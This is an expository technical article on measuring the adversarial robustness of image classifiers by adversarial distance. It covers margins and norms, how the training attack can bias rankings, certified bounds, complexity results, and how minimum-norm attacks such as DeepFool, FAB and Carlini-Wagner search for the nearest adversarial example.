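# Estimating classifier robustness from adversarial distance without favouring the training attack

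## What adversarial distance measures

Adversarial distance is an estimate of how much an input has to change before a classifier changes its label. A classifier here means any function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "dog" or "truck". Neural networks that classify images very accurately will often switch labels after a carefully chosen change that is too small for a person to notice. The altered image is an adversarial example, and the list of numbers added to the original is a perturbation.

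Security is the obvious reason to measure adversarial distance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives others, including studying worst cases that random testing misses. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a search that aims for failures may find one quickly.

### Norms and the margin

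Evaluators mostly use four measures of a perturbation's size. The l0 norm (strictly a count, not a norm) is the number of values that change. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0) has an l0 size of 2, an l1 size of 0.7, an l2 size of 0.5 and an l-infinity size of 0.4. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence from l0 to l-infinity as running from sparse to dense perturbations. An l0 search tends to change a few pixels heavily, while an l-infinity search tends to change nearly all of them slightly. A common l-infinity limit for colour images is 8/255, meaning no colour value may change by more than 8 on its 0–255 scale.

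The margin of a classifier at an input is the smallest perturbation, in a stated norm, that changes the label:

margin(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Geometrically, adversarial distance is the distance from an input x to the decision boundary, the surface where one label changes to another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives an exact formula for this distance, called the margin, for a linear classifier with two labels. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset and assigns the label by the sign of the result. The margin is the absolute value of that result divided by a norm of the weights: the l2 norm for the l2 margin, the l1 norm for the l-infinity margin, and the l-infinity norm for the l1 margin. For example, with weights (3, 4), no offset and the input (1, 1), the sum is 7, so the l2 margin is 7/5 = 1.4, the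 l-infinity margin is 7/7 = 1 and the l1 margin is 7/4 = 1.75. Because the margin depends on the norm, a distance means little unless its norm is stated.

Neural networks allow no such formula in general, and searching the space around an image exhaustively is infeasible. Evaluators instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches near x for a point with a different label. The adversarial distance is the distance from x to the closest such point the attack finds. It is an upper bound on the margin, because any x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x) is one of the points over which the margin takes its minimum, so margin(x) ≤ ‖x′ − x‖. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* that this guarantee holds however loose the bound is. The excess is the adversarial distance minus the margin. It is never negative, it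 is zero after a perfect search, and it can't be known without knowing the margin.

### Adversarial training

The main way to make a classifier more robust is to train it on adversarial examples. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical recipe in which developers run an attack on a network, add the adversarial examples it finds to the training set with their correct labels, and train a new network. With faster attacks, they can generate the examples during training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the classifier's loss, its penalty for a wrong answer, changes with each input value, and shifts every value by the same fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves a ball of chosen radius around the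 original input, projects the point back into the ball. The attack used during training is called the training attack. It can also be learned, as in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021), where a second network is trained alongside the classifier to generate the examples. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat but increases the average size of the perturbation needed to change the label.

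### From distances to a score

An evaluation produces one distance per test input, so comparing classifiers requires a summary of these distances. The mean is the oldest choice. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) used it and compared it with the average perturbation that turns a training point into a training point of the opposite class. A classifier is not robust if its mean distance is far below that average. The median is also common, and is the perturbation size at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs.

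Most published comparisons fix a perturbation size in advance and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right when perturbations up to that size are allowed. This is convenient, but it discards much of the information about how the classifier handles smaller or larger perturbations. Siedel and colleagues imagine a classifier that resists perturbations just short of the fixed size on every input, which would score 0%, the same as a classifier with no robustness at all.

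The choice of size can also decide who wins. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, at three l-infinity sizes that are all ordinary in the literature. Their error rates convert to these robust accuracies:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
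|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for l1 and l-infinity together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255 but is the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that rankings at some sizes do not guarantee the ranking at others. For any two disjoint sets of sizes, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size in one set and the second is more robust at every size in the other. Of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found the same instability among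 newer defences in *Adversarial Frontiers*, where moving the size away from the usual benchmark value changed the rank of nearly all the defences they compared.

The remedy is to plot robust accuracy at every perturbation size. The resulting robustness curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as the perturbation size grows. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the name, plot the error instead, so their curves rise. A reader can see where two curves cross.

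A curve also has an area under it, and that area turns out to be the mean distance in another form. Suppose a classifier labels three inputs correctly and their distances are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. All three survive perturbations smaller than 0.5, so the curve sits at 1 until there. It then drops to 2/3 until 1.0, to 1/3 until 1.5, and to zero afterwards. The area is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 1.0,

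and the mean of the three distances is also 1.0. The reason is general. An input at distance d adds a strip of length d to the area, because it counts as correct at every size up to d and at none beyond, and the curve is the average of these strips. Tibo and colleagues use the same step to show that integrating over perturbation size gives the average margin when the distances are exact. With adversarial distances in place of margins, the area is too large by exactly the mean excess. If a weak attack reports 0.9 for the first input instead of 0.5, the area rises from 1.0 to about 1.13. The median stays at 1.0, as it happens, while robust accuracy at size 0.75 jumps from 2/3 to 1.

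The identity holds only for the whole curve. Evaluators who stop at perturbation size ε get the mean with each distance capped at ε. In the example, this is about 0.83 for ε = 1.0.

Bastani and colleagues use two numbers to describe the margins at such a threshold. Adversarial frequency is the probability that an input's margin is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average margin among those inputs only. In the example, with ε = 1.0, the frequency is 2/3 and the severity is (0.5 + 1.0)/2 = 0.75. Despite the name, a smaller severity is worse, because the failures lie closer to the original inputs. They consider frequency more important and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. The capped area can be calculated from the two numbers, since 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 1.0 is again about 0.83.

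### Conventions that change the result

Two evaluators with the same classifier, attack and test images can still report different scores, for example because they use different reference labels. The margin as defined above compares f(x + δ) with the classifier's own prediction f(x), so it needs no true labels and, as Etmann and colleagues note, evaluators can estimate it on unlabelled data. Many papers instead test whether the perturbed input still receives its true label. Göpfert and colleagues use the name "margin curve" for the version based on predictions, which starts at zero error, and "robustness curve" for the version based on true labels, which starts at the classifier's ordinary error rate. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust when judged against its own predictions, even though it is wrong about nearly everything before any attack. Tibo and colleagues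 accept this consequence deliberately because they want robustness and accuracy to be separate properties.

With the true label as reference, an input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. Some evaluators keep these zeros and others leave the inputs out. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), for instance, computes an attack's success rate over the correctly classified inputs only. This choice can reverse a ranking. If misclassified inputs are left out, a classifier with 90% accuracy and a mean distance of 1.0 on the inputs it gets right ranks below a second classifier with 80% accuracy and a mean of 1.1. If they count as zero, the means become 0.90 and 0.88, and the first classifier ranks higher. For the same reason, Cinà and colleagues warn that areas under the curve are not directly comparable between models whose ordinary accuracies differ.

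Evaluators must also decide how to count inputs on which the attack finds no adversarial example. If the attack fails on the input at 1.5 in the three-input example, averaging over successes alone gives 0.75, which leaves out the classifier's most robust input. Entering a large stand-in value for the failure, say 10, gives about 3.8. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2018 competition between attacks and defences whose organisers entered the distance to a uniform grey image for every failure. They then scored each model by its median, so that a few very large values could not dominate. The median also becomes unusable if the attack fails too often, and *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) omits the line from its plots of median distance wherever an attack succeeded on fewer than half the inputs. A failure may also indicate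 a problem with the attack. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack ought to succeed on practically every input, and Cinà and colleagues treat a shortfall as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly.

### Scoring with the training attack

All of these scores are calculated from distances that may be too large. A comparison between classifiers could still be valid if the excess were about the same for each, but adversarial training gives a reason to expect it to differ, because it adjusts a network until one particular attack performs badly against it. The attack may perform badly because the adversarial examples are now further away, or because they are about as close as before but in places the attack no longer searches.

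Bastani and colleagues raised this objection in 2016, when it was usual to train a network with an attack and measure the improvement with the same attack. They argued that a network can overfit to an attack much as it can overfit to its training data, and they reported a network that had improved when measured with its training attack but not when measured with another. Tibo and colleagues chose not to score their classifiers with the generator that had helped to train them, saying that this would give their own models an "unfair advantage".

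Risse and colleagues estimated their l-infinity curves with PGD, the same attack used to train the adversarially trained network in their comparison. Their results don't show that this distorted the ranking, and the network's poor performance at 8/255 doesn't suggest favouritism. However, its lead of a few points at 1/255 may be inflated by the shared attack.

Suppose two classifiers both have a margin of 1.0 at some image. An attack that neither was trained against might find adversarial examples at a distance of 1.1 for both. The attack used to train the first classifier might find one at 1.1 for the second but nothing closer than 1.6 for the first. Measured with that attack alone, the first classifier looks about 45% more robust, although it has only learned to resist that attack and its margin is no larger.

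## What theory says about comparing classifiers by an upper estimate

How much uneven excess a ranking can tolerate follows from splitting each score into two parts. Since each adversarial distance is a margin plus an excess, over a set of test inputs

mean adversarial distance = mean margin + mean excess.

Suppose classifier B has a larger mean margin than classifier A. Subtracting A's score from B's gives

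score(B) − score(A) = [margin(B) − margin(A)] − [excess(A) − excess(B)].

Suppose classifier B has a larger true margin than classifier A, and each upper estimate exceeds the true margin by some excess. The estimates rank B first unless A's excess is larger than B's by at least the difference in margin. If B has the larger excess, the order is right but the estimates overstate B's lead.

When an attack overestimates margins, the consistency of the overestimate matters more for ranking classifiers than its size. An attack that adds 0.5 to every margin preserves the differences between them, and one that adds 50% preserves their order and ratios. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) argue similarly that, for measuring a single classifier, an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be about as useful as an exact one for many purposes, since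 the evaluator could correct for it. The same correction works for a comparison only if the attack overestimates by 10% for every classifier compared.

A similar equation holds for robust accuracy. At perturbation size ε, the estimate equals the true robust accuracy plus the share of inputs whose margin is at most ε but whose adversarial distance is above it. An error in the distance therefore matters only if it crosses ε, and then an error of 0.01 counts as much as an error of 1.0. As a result, the same set of distances can rank two classifiers correctly at one perturbation size and wrongly at another.

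### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the excess can be calculated by hand. For example, a classifier with weights w = (1, 7) and no offset gives w·x = 10 at x = (3, 1). The shortest l2 path from x to the decision boundary runs parallel to w and ends at (2.8, −0.4), so the l2 margin is 10/√50, about 1.41.

FGSM subtracts the same amount t from both inputs because both weights are positive, and the sum falls by 8 for every unit of t. The sum reaches zero at t = 1.25, at the point (1.75, −0.25). This perturbation has an l2 length of 1.25 × √2, or about 1.77, 25% more than the margin.

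The excess arises because an attack built for the l-infinity norm is used to measure an l2 distance. FGSM found the l-infinity margin exactly, 10/8 = 1.25, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, notes that the method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier.

An error of 25% can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier computes x₁ + x₂ − 1.8. At the same input, its output is 2.2 and its l2 margin is 2.2/√2, about 1.56, so it is more robust than the first. Its weights are equal, so the FGSM direction is also the shortest l2 path and the excess is zero. FGSM therefore gives 1.77 for the less robust classifier and 1.56 for the more robust one. The ranking reverses because the excesses differ by 0.35, while the margins differ by only 0.14.

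The margin formulas for l1, l2 and l-infinity are cases of a general one. For p of at least 1, the lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p, and for a linear classifier with offset b

margin(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lq norm is the dual of the lp norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are each other's. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the formula by growing an lp ball around x until it touches the boundary. A shorter proof uses Hölder's inequality, by which |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖q × ‖δ‖p. A perturbation δ must change the sum by at least |w·x + b| to reach the boundary, so ‖δ‖p must be at least the value in the formula. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the direction of a perturbation that achieves this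 minimum, in which each input moves in proportion to |w_i|^(q − 1), where w_i is its weight. For l2, inputs move in proportion to their weights, and for l-infinity they all move equally, as in FGSM.

For d inputs with non-zero weights, the FGSM distance is √d × ‖w‖2/‖w‖1 times the l2 margin. This factor is 1 when all the weights are the same size and grows as they become less even. It is about 9 for 100 inputs when one weight is 1 and the other 99 are 0.001.

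Training against FGSM can change how far FGSM overestimates the l2 margin, even without gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues show that training logistic regression on FGSM examples resembles adding a penalty on the l1 norm of the weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found the same kind of effect in linear models fitted to data from 442 diabetes patients. Training against l-infinity perturbations gave coefficients almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, a method that penalises the l1 norm and sets many weights to zero. Weights that shrink without reaching zero increase FGSM's l2 excess, but weights of exactly zero don't, because FGSM leaves those inputs unchanged.

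Linear classifiers also show that scoring with the training attack can be fair. In the l-infinity norm, FGSM finds the exact margin of a linear classifier however it was trained, so the excess is zero for every such classifier, including those trained with FGSM.

Even a very poor search can rank linear classifiers correctly. Franceschi and colleagues proved that random l2 noise must be about √d times as long as the margin before it changes a linear classifier's label with a given small probability. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 input values, √d is about 55. Because random l2 noise has no preferred direction, this factor is the same for every linear classifier with the same number of inputs. Distances measured this way therefore preserve the order of the margins, whereas FGSM reversed that order in the example above with a maximum error of only 25%.

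### Adding attacks to a pool

Evaluators often run several attacks on each input and keep the smallest distance found. Marro and Lombardi use such an attack pool because some attacks should do well on inputs where others do poorly.

Adding an attack to a pool can't make any estimate worse. Let P(x) be the smallest distance the pool has found at x, and let a(x) be the distance found by a new attack, counted as infinite if the attack fails. The new estimate is the smaller of the two, so it is no larger than P(x). Like any adversarial distance, it is no smaller than the margin. Every input's excess therefore shrinks or stays the same, and so does the mean excess.

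The ranking can still get worse, because the new attack may improve the estimate for one classifier but not the other. In an example with invented numbers, classifier A has a margin of 1.0 and classifier B has a margin of 1.2.

| Attacks in the pool | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Excess for A | Excess for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | B (correct) |
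| 1 and 2 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | A (wrong) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | B (correct) |

Attack 2 cuts B's excess from 0.30 to 0.05 and leaves A's unchanged. The estimates are now more accurate, but they rank the classifiers in the wrong order, because A's excess is larger than B's by 0.35, more than the 0.20 difference in margin. Attack 3 finds closer adversarial examples for A that the other attacks missed, which restores the correct order.

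Suppose A's developers trained it against attack 2. A has learned to resist this attack and B hasn't, so including the attack lowers only B's score. A developer who proposes a classifier together with a new attack can gain from this even though every distance in the table is a valid upper bound.

Leaving the training attack out of the pool can correct the ranking or make it wrong. If the developers trained A against attack 2, leaving that attack out of the two-attack pool restores the correct order, although A still has the larger excess and B's lead is 0.10 instead of 0.20. But suppose they trained A against attack 3, and this attack still works better on A than the other two. Removing it from the full pool raises A's estimate from 1.05 to 1.40 and wrongly puts A first, so the rule favours the developers it was meant to restrain. Close relatives of the removed attack may also remain in the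 pool and fail on A for the same reason.

The reliable remedy is to find an attack that works well on A, whether or not A's developers used it in training. But the evaluator sees only the estimates, and so cannot tell from the second row of the table that 1.40 is a poor estimate and 1.25 a good one.

### When a ranking is proved

A ranking becomes certain when a lower bound for one classifier is above an upper bound for the other. A certified lower bound is a distance within which a proof rules out any adversarial example. If B's certified lower bound is larger than A's adversarial distance, then

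margin(B) ≥ certified lower bound(B) > adversarial distance(A) ≥ margin(A).

The argument works for a single input and for means over the same inputs. It also works for robust accuracy. B is more robust at size ε if it is provably correct on a larger share of inputs than A classifies correctly under the attacks. No other rule can prove a strict ranking from such bounds alone, because when B's lower bound is at or below A's adversarial distance, A's margin could be as large as B's or larger.

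The rule also avoids favouring a classifier trained against one of the attacks. The proof doesn't use the winner's adversarial distances, so a classifier can't win by resisting an attack. If the loser resists the attacks, its adversarial distance will be too large, which may prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. Adding attacks to the pool can therefore settle undecided comparisons without overturning settled ones.

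In the illustration, a certified lower bound of 1.10 for B would prove that B is more robust than A once attack 3 had lowered A's estimate to 1.05. While A's estimate was still 1.40, even knowing B's exact margin would not have shown which classifier was more robust.

Certified lower bounds are hard to use in practice because they tend to be loose. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compute them for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Their method finds the range of values that can reach each unit when the input varies within a ball. If the range includes both signs, the method encloses the unit's response between two straight lines. For a range from −1 to 3, the response to a value y lies between 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). Carrying these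 limits through the layers gives limits on the network's outputs. If those limits guarantee that the predicted label keeps the highest output, the ball contains no adversarial example.

Each pair of lines loosens the bound somewhat. On small networks, the bounds were two to three times smaller than the exact margins. If B's bound is half its margin, the rule can place B above A only when B's margin is more than twice A's adversarial distance. Comparing the two certified lower bounds doesn't avoid the problem, because it may favour the classifier that is easier to certify.

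### Hardness in the worst case

The exact margin would settle every comparison, but no known algorithm computes it quickly for all ReLU networks, and probably none exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

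Checking a proposed adversarial example is easy, since it only requires running the classifier, but finding one can be hard because a ReLU network can compute a logical formula. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds such a network from a list of clauses like "a or b or not c", where each letter is true or false. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses is a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input per letter, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and outputs the number of satisfied clauses. Fractional inputs never produce a higher output than the true-or-false assignment they round to, so allowing them doesn't avoid the problem.

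The classifier labels an input "yes" if the output equals the total number of clauses and "no" otherwise. The input whose coordinates are all ½ gives an output of 0, so its label is "no". Every true-or-false assignment lies within l-infinity distance ½ of this point. An adversarial example exists within that distance exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together, so an algorithm that always found adversarial examples would also solve the logical problem.

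Ranking two classifiers by robustness is no easier in the worst case than measuring the robustness of one. If one of the two is a linear classifier with a known margin of ε, deciding whether a ReLU network has a larger margin is the same as deciding whether the network has no adversarial example within ε.

Approximating the margin is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the l1 margin within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

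Robust training is harder still. Marro and Lombardi studied the problem of choosing a network's parameters from an allowed set so that its label stays constant throughout a ball around an input. Even checking a proposed solution means solving the attacker's problem of finding a point in the ball that changes the label. They proved that the training problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains NP and which researchers believe is strictly larger, even when the network has to be robust at only one input.

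They suggest that this asymmetry helps to explain why researchers keep breaking published defences. This is plausible, but the theorem can't establish it, because the theorem concerns worst-case networks and the broken defences are particular networks with their own weaknesses. Developers train ReLU networks every day, although Wurm notes that training them is complete for ∃ℝ, another class that contains NP, even with no robustness requirement.

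### What hardness does not imply about typical networks

Worst-case hardness means that no fast algorithm succeeds on every network, assuming that P and NP differ, but the excess of attacks may still be small on the networks people use. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose networks to suit their proofs without asking how likely such networks are to arise, and they leave the average case open. In their measurements on small trained networks, pools of attacks came within a few per cent of the exact margin on average.

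Some large families of networks are provably easy to attack. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights and d inputs, at inputs of length √d. With high probability, the output and its gradient are both around 1 in size, and the gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear classifier near the input, and one gradient step of length around 1 changes the label. For an image with 3,072 values, this is about 1/55 of the input's length. Where the network is this close to linear, an l2 gradient step that stops at the boundary should also have very little excess. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step also works on random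 networks with more layers.

The hard cases do not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, however. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds a small random error to every weight of an adversarially chosen network. If exact verification then became fast on average for every such network, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which most researchers think is false. The noise does not help because the output gap between the "yes" and "no" cases and the combined effect of the noise both grow with the number of clauses, and the gap stays larger when the noise is small enough. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

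Verification also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the best possible method for some basic verification problems is essentially simple enumeration, which takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

None of these theorems gives the amount by which the upper estimate exceeds the true adversarial distance for a particular trained network, and adversarial training may make the easy cases harder. Bubeck and colleagues point out that networks trained against one-step gradient attacks become somewhat robust to them but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

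## How attacks search for the nearest adversarial example

Attacks differ mainly in how they balance changing the label against staying close to the original input, and they fail for different reasons.

### The search problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the problem for an image x with values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label t:

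minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The second condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. For a linear classifier, it can make the distance larger than the closed-form distance, because the shortest path to the boundary may leave the box. When computing the margin, the adversarial example can have any wrong label.

A minimum-norm attack tries to find the adversarial example nearest to the input. PGD is instead a fixed-budget attack, which looks for any adversarial example within a given distance of the input. Its objective does not favour closer ones.

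Attacks search using the logits, which are the scores a network computes for each class before picking the highest. The label is a poor guide because it stays constant until the input crosses a decision boundary. The logit gap is the logit of the original label minus the highest other logit. It usually shrinks gradually as the input approaches the boundary, where it is zero.

### Penalty methods

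Szegedy and colleagues moved the condition on the label into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) within the box.

The loss is low when the network assigns the target label t with confidence. If the constant c is large, the perturbation stays small but may not reach the target class. If c is small, the perturbation reaches the class but is larger than necessary. The attack solves the problem repeatedly with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to find the c that gives the closest adversarial example. This would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss of a neural network generally isn't, so the optimiser can settle in a local minimum.

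Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the constant on the other term and replaced the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0).

Once the target class has the highest logit, the second term is zero and the optimiser only has to reduce the distance. Writing each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1) satisfies the box constraint by keeping the value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can vary w freely.

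The attack finds c by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the first steps moved quickly towards the target class and the adversarial examples were farther from the original images. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library, replaces the stored adversarial example only when a new one is closer, so a bad value of c wastes time but doesn't make the estimate worse.

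The smallest successful c does not always give the smallest distance. Its distance was within 5% of the best c's on 70% of inputs and within 30% on 98%. The search also takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. If each pass counts as one query, that is 400,000 queries per image and target class, whereas Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image in their benchmark.

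An optional setting makes the attack continue until the target class leads by a chosen margin. This produces more confident mistakes but pushes the example past the decision boundary, so evaluators who want to measure the distance to the boundary should set this margin to zero.

### Repeated linearisation

DeepFool dispenses with the constant. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear around the current point, jump to where the linear version would change its label, and repeat from there. For a classifier with two labels and output F, each l2 step is

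x_new = x − F(x) · ∇F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖²,

where ∇F is the gradient. With more labels, the attack computes the linear distance to every other class and steps towards the nearest. It stops as soon as the label changes. Since the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, it finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it, which adds a small excess even for a linear classifier.

DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Suppose a classifier with two unrestricted inputs takes its label from the sign of x₁² + x₂ − 1. At the original input (0, 0), the gradient points along x₂, so DeepFool steps to (0, 1) and returns a distance of 1.02 after the final lengthening. The nearest boundary points are (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5), at a distance of about 0.87. DeepFool misses them because the gradient at the starting point has no x₁ component.

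DeepFool was nevertheless an improvement. It found the smallest average distance on every network where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with FGSM and the L-BFGS method. Their results also show how much a robustness comparison can depend on the attack. They measured two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network in Network, by perturbation length relative to image length. LeNet looked more robust with all three attacks, but the difference was about 8% with FGSM, 30% with DeepFool and 63% with L-BFGS.

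### Following the boundary

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced, adds a pull towards the original input. At each step it makes the same linear approximation as DeepFool and finds two points on the approximate boundary: the one nearest the current point and the one nearest the original input. It then moves to a weighted average,

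x_new = (1 − α) · (nearest to current point) + α · (nearest to original input).

The weight α is larger when the current point is further from the boundary, and is capped at 0.1 in the tests on small images. The full attack also steps slightly past the approximate boundary. DeepFool stops when the label changes, but FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original input and continues, so it can find a series of closer examples. FAB also finds the two points within the box constraint, whereas DeepFool ignores the box and clips invalid values afterwards.

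In the two-input example, FAB also goes straight to (0, 1) at first, because the gradient has no sideways component along that path, so it needs a random restart. Starting from (0.3, 0.4), and without the extra step past the boundary, it finds its first two adversarial examples at distances of about 0.94 and 0.90, already closer to the margin of 0.87.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Bethge and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that starts from a point the network already labels differently from the original input, such as an image of another class, and searches between the two for a point on the boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary. At each step it chooses the point closest to the original input that lies on a linear approximation of the boundary, inside the box of valid inputs and within a short distance of the current point. This helps when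 gradients near the original input are uninformative, since the attack mostly uses gradients at the boundary. However, it needs an adversarial starting point, and it may follow one stretch of boundary to its nearest point while a separate stretch lies closer.

### Adapting the radius

Another family sets a radius for the perturbation and changes it during the run. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an l2 attack from 2019, scales the gradient to a standard length, takes a step, and then rescales the whole perturbation to the current radius ε. The next radius is

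ε(1 − γ) if the label has changed, and ε(1 + γ) if it hasn't,

where γ is a small number such as 0.05. The gradient decides only the direction, so a network with very small gradients doesn't slow the search unless they become too small to compute.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from 2021, extends the idea to the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms. It also stores the smallest successful perturbation found so far, and after each success it reduces the radius to that perturbation's size or below. The radius changes by smaller amounts as the run goes on, which lets the search settle close to the boundary.

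In 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined this rule with Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to make APGDmin. The attack sets its first radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like DeepFool's first step. When a step succeeds, the radius then shrinks towards the best distance found so far, and when a step fails, it grows. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve its step size and resume from its best adversarial example.

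These methods can still end at a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. Each step starts from the current point, so the search tends to close in on the part of the boundary it reached first. Shrinking the radius too early makes this worse because it leaves little room to move to another part.

### Changing the penalty during a run

Carlini and Wagner's attack starts again for every new c. Primal-dual methods adjust the weight within a single run. They work with the quantity

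‖δ‖ + λ · (logit gap at x + δ),

and alternate between two steps. One changes δ to lower the quantity. The other raises the weight λ while the original label still has the highest logit and lowers it once another label takes over.

Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), from 2021, handles the norm with a separate proximal step that shrinks the perturbation. For the l1 norm, this step moves each component of the perturbation towards zero by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if its magnitude was smaller than that amount. With an amount of 0.1, the perturbation (0.3, −0.05) becomes (0.2, 0). Ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across zero and leave many tiny changes behind. PDGD, a simpler variant without the proximal step, is used for the l2 norm, whose gradient is smooth away from zero.

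The augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA, also from 2021, adds a penalty that grows faster than the logit gap itself. In the textbook version of the method, the weight changes by

λ_new = max(0, λ + ρ · logit gap),

where ρ sets how strongly it reacts. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a gap of 2 raises λ to 2, and a gap of −1 at the next step lowers it to 1.5. ALMA smooths these changes and increases ρ if the gap is not closing.

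The attack adjusts the weight only after the perturbation has moved. If the weight is too high, the perturbation overshoots the boundary, and if it is too low, the input returns to its original label. The last point of a run may therefore be further from the original input than an earlier one, or not adversarial at all.

The l0 norm causes a different difficulty because it counts changed values, and a count gives no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner ran their l2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing pixels that had little effect on the result. Sigma-zero, from 2024, replaces the count with the smooth sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all values, where δᵢ is the change to value i. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 and a change of 0.001 contributes 0.001, so the sum approximately counts the substantial changes. The attack also sets changes below a threshold to zero, and adapts that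 threshold as it runs.

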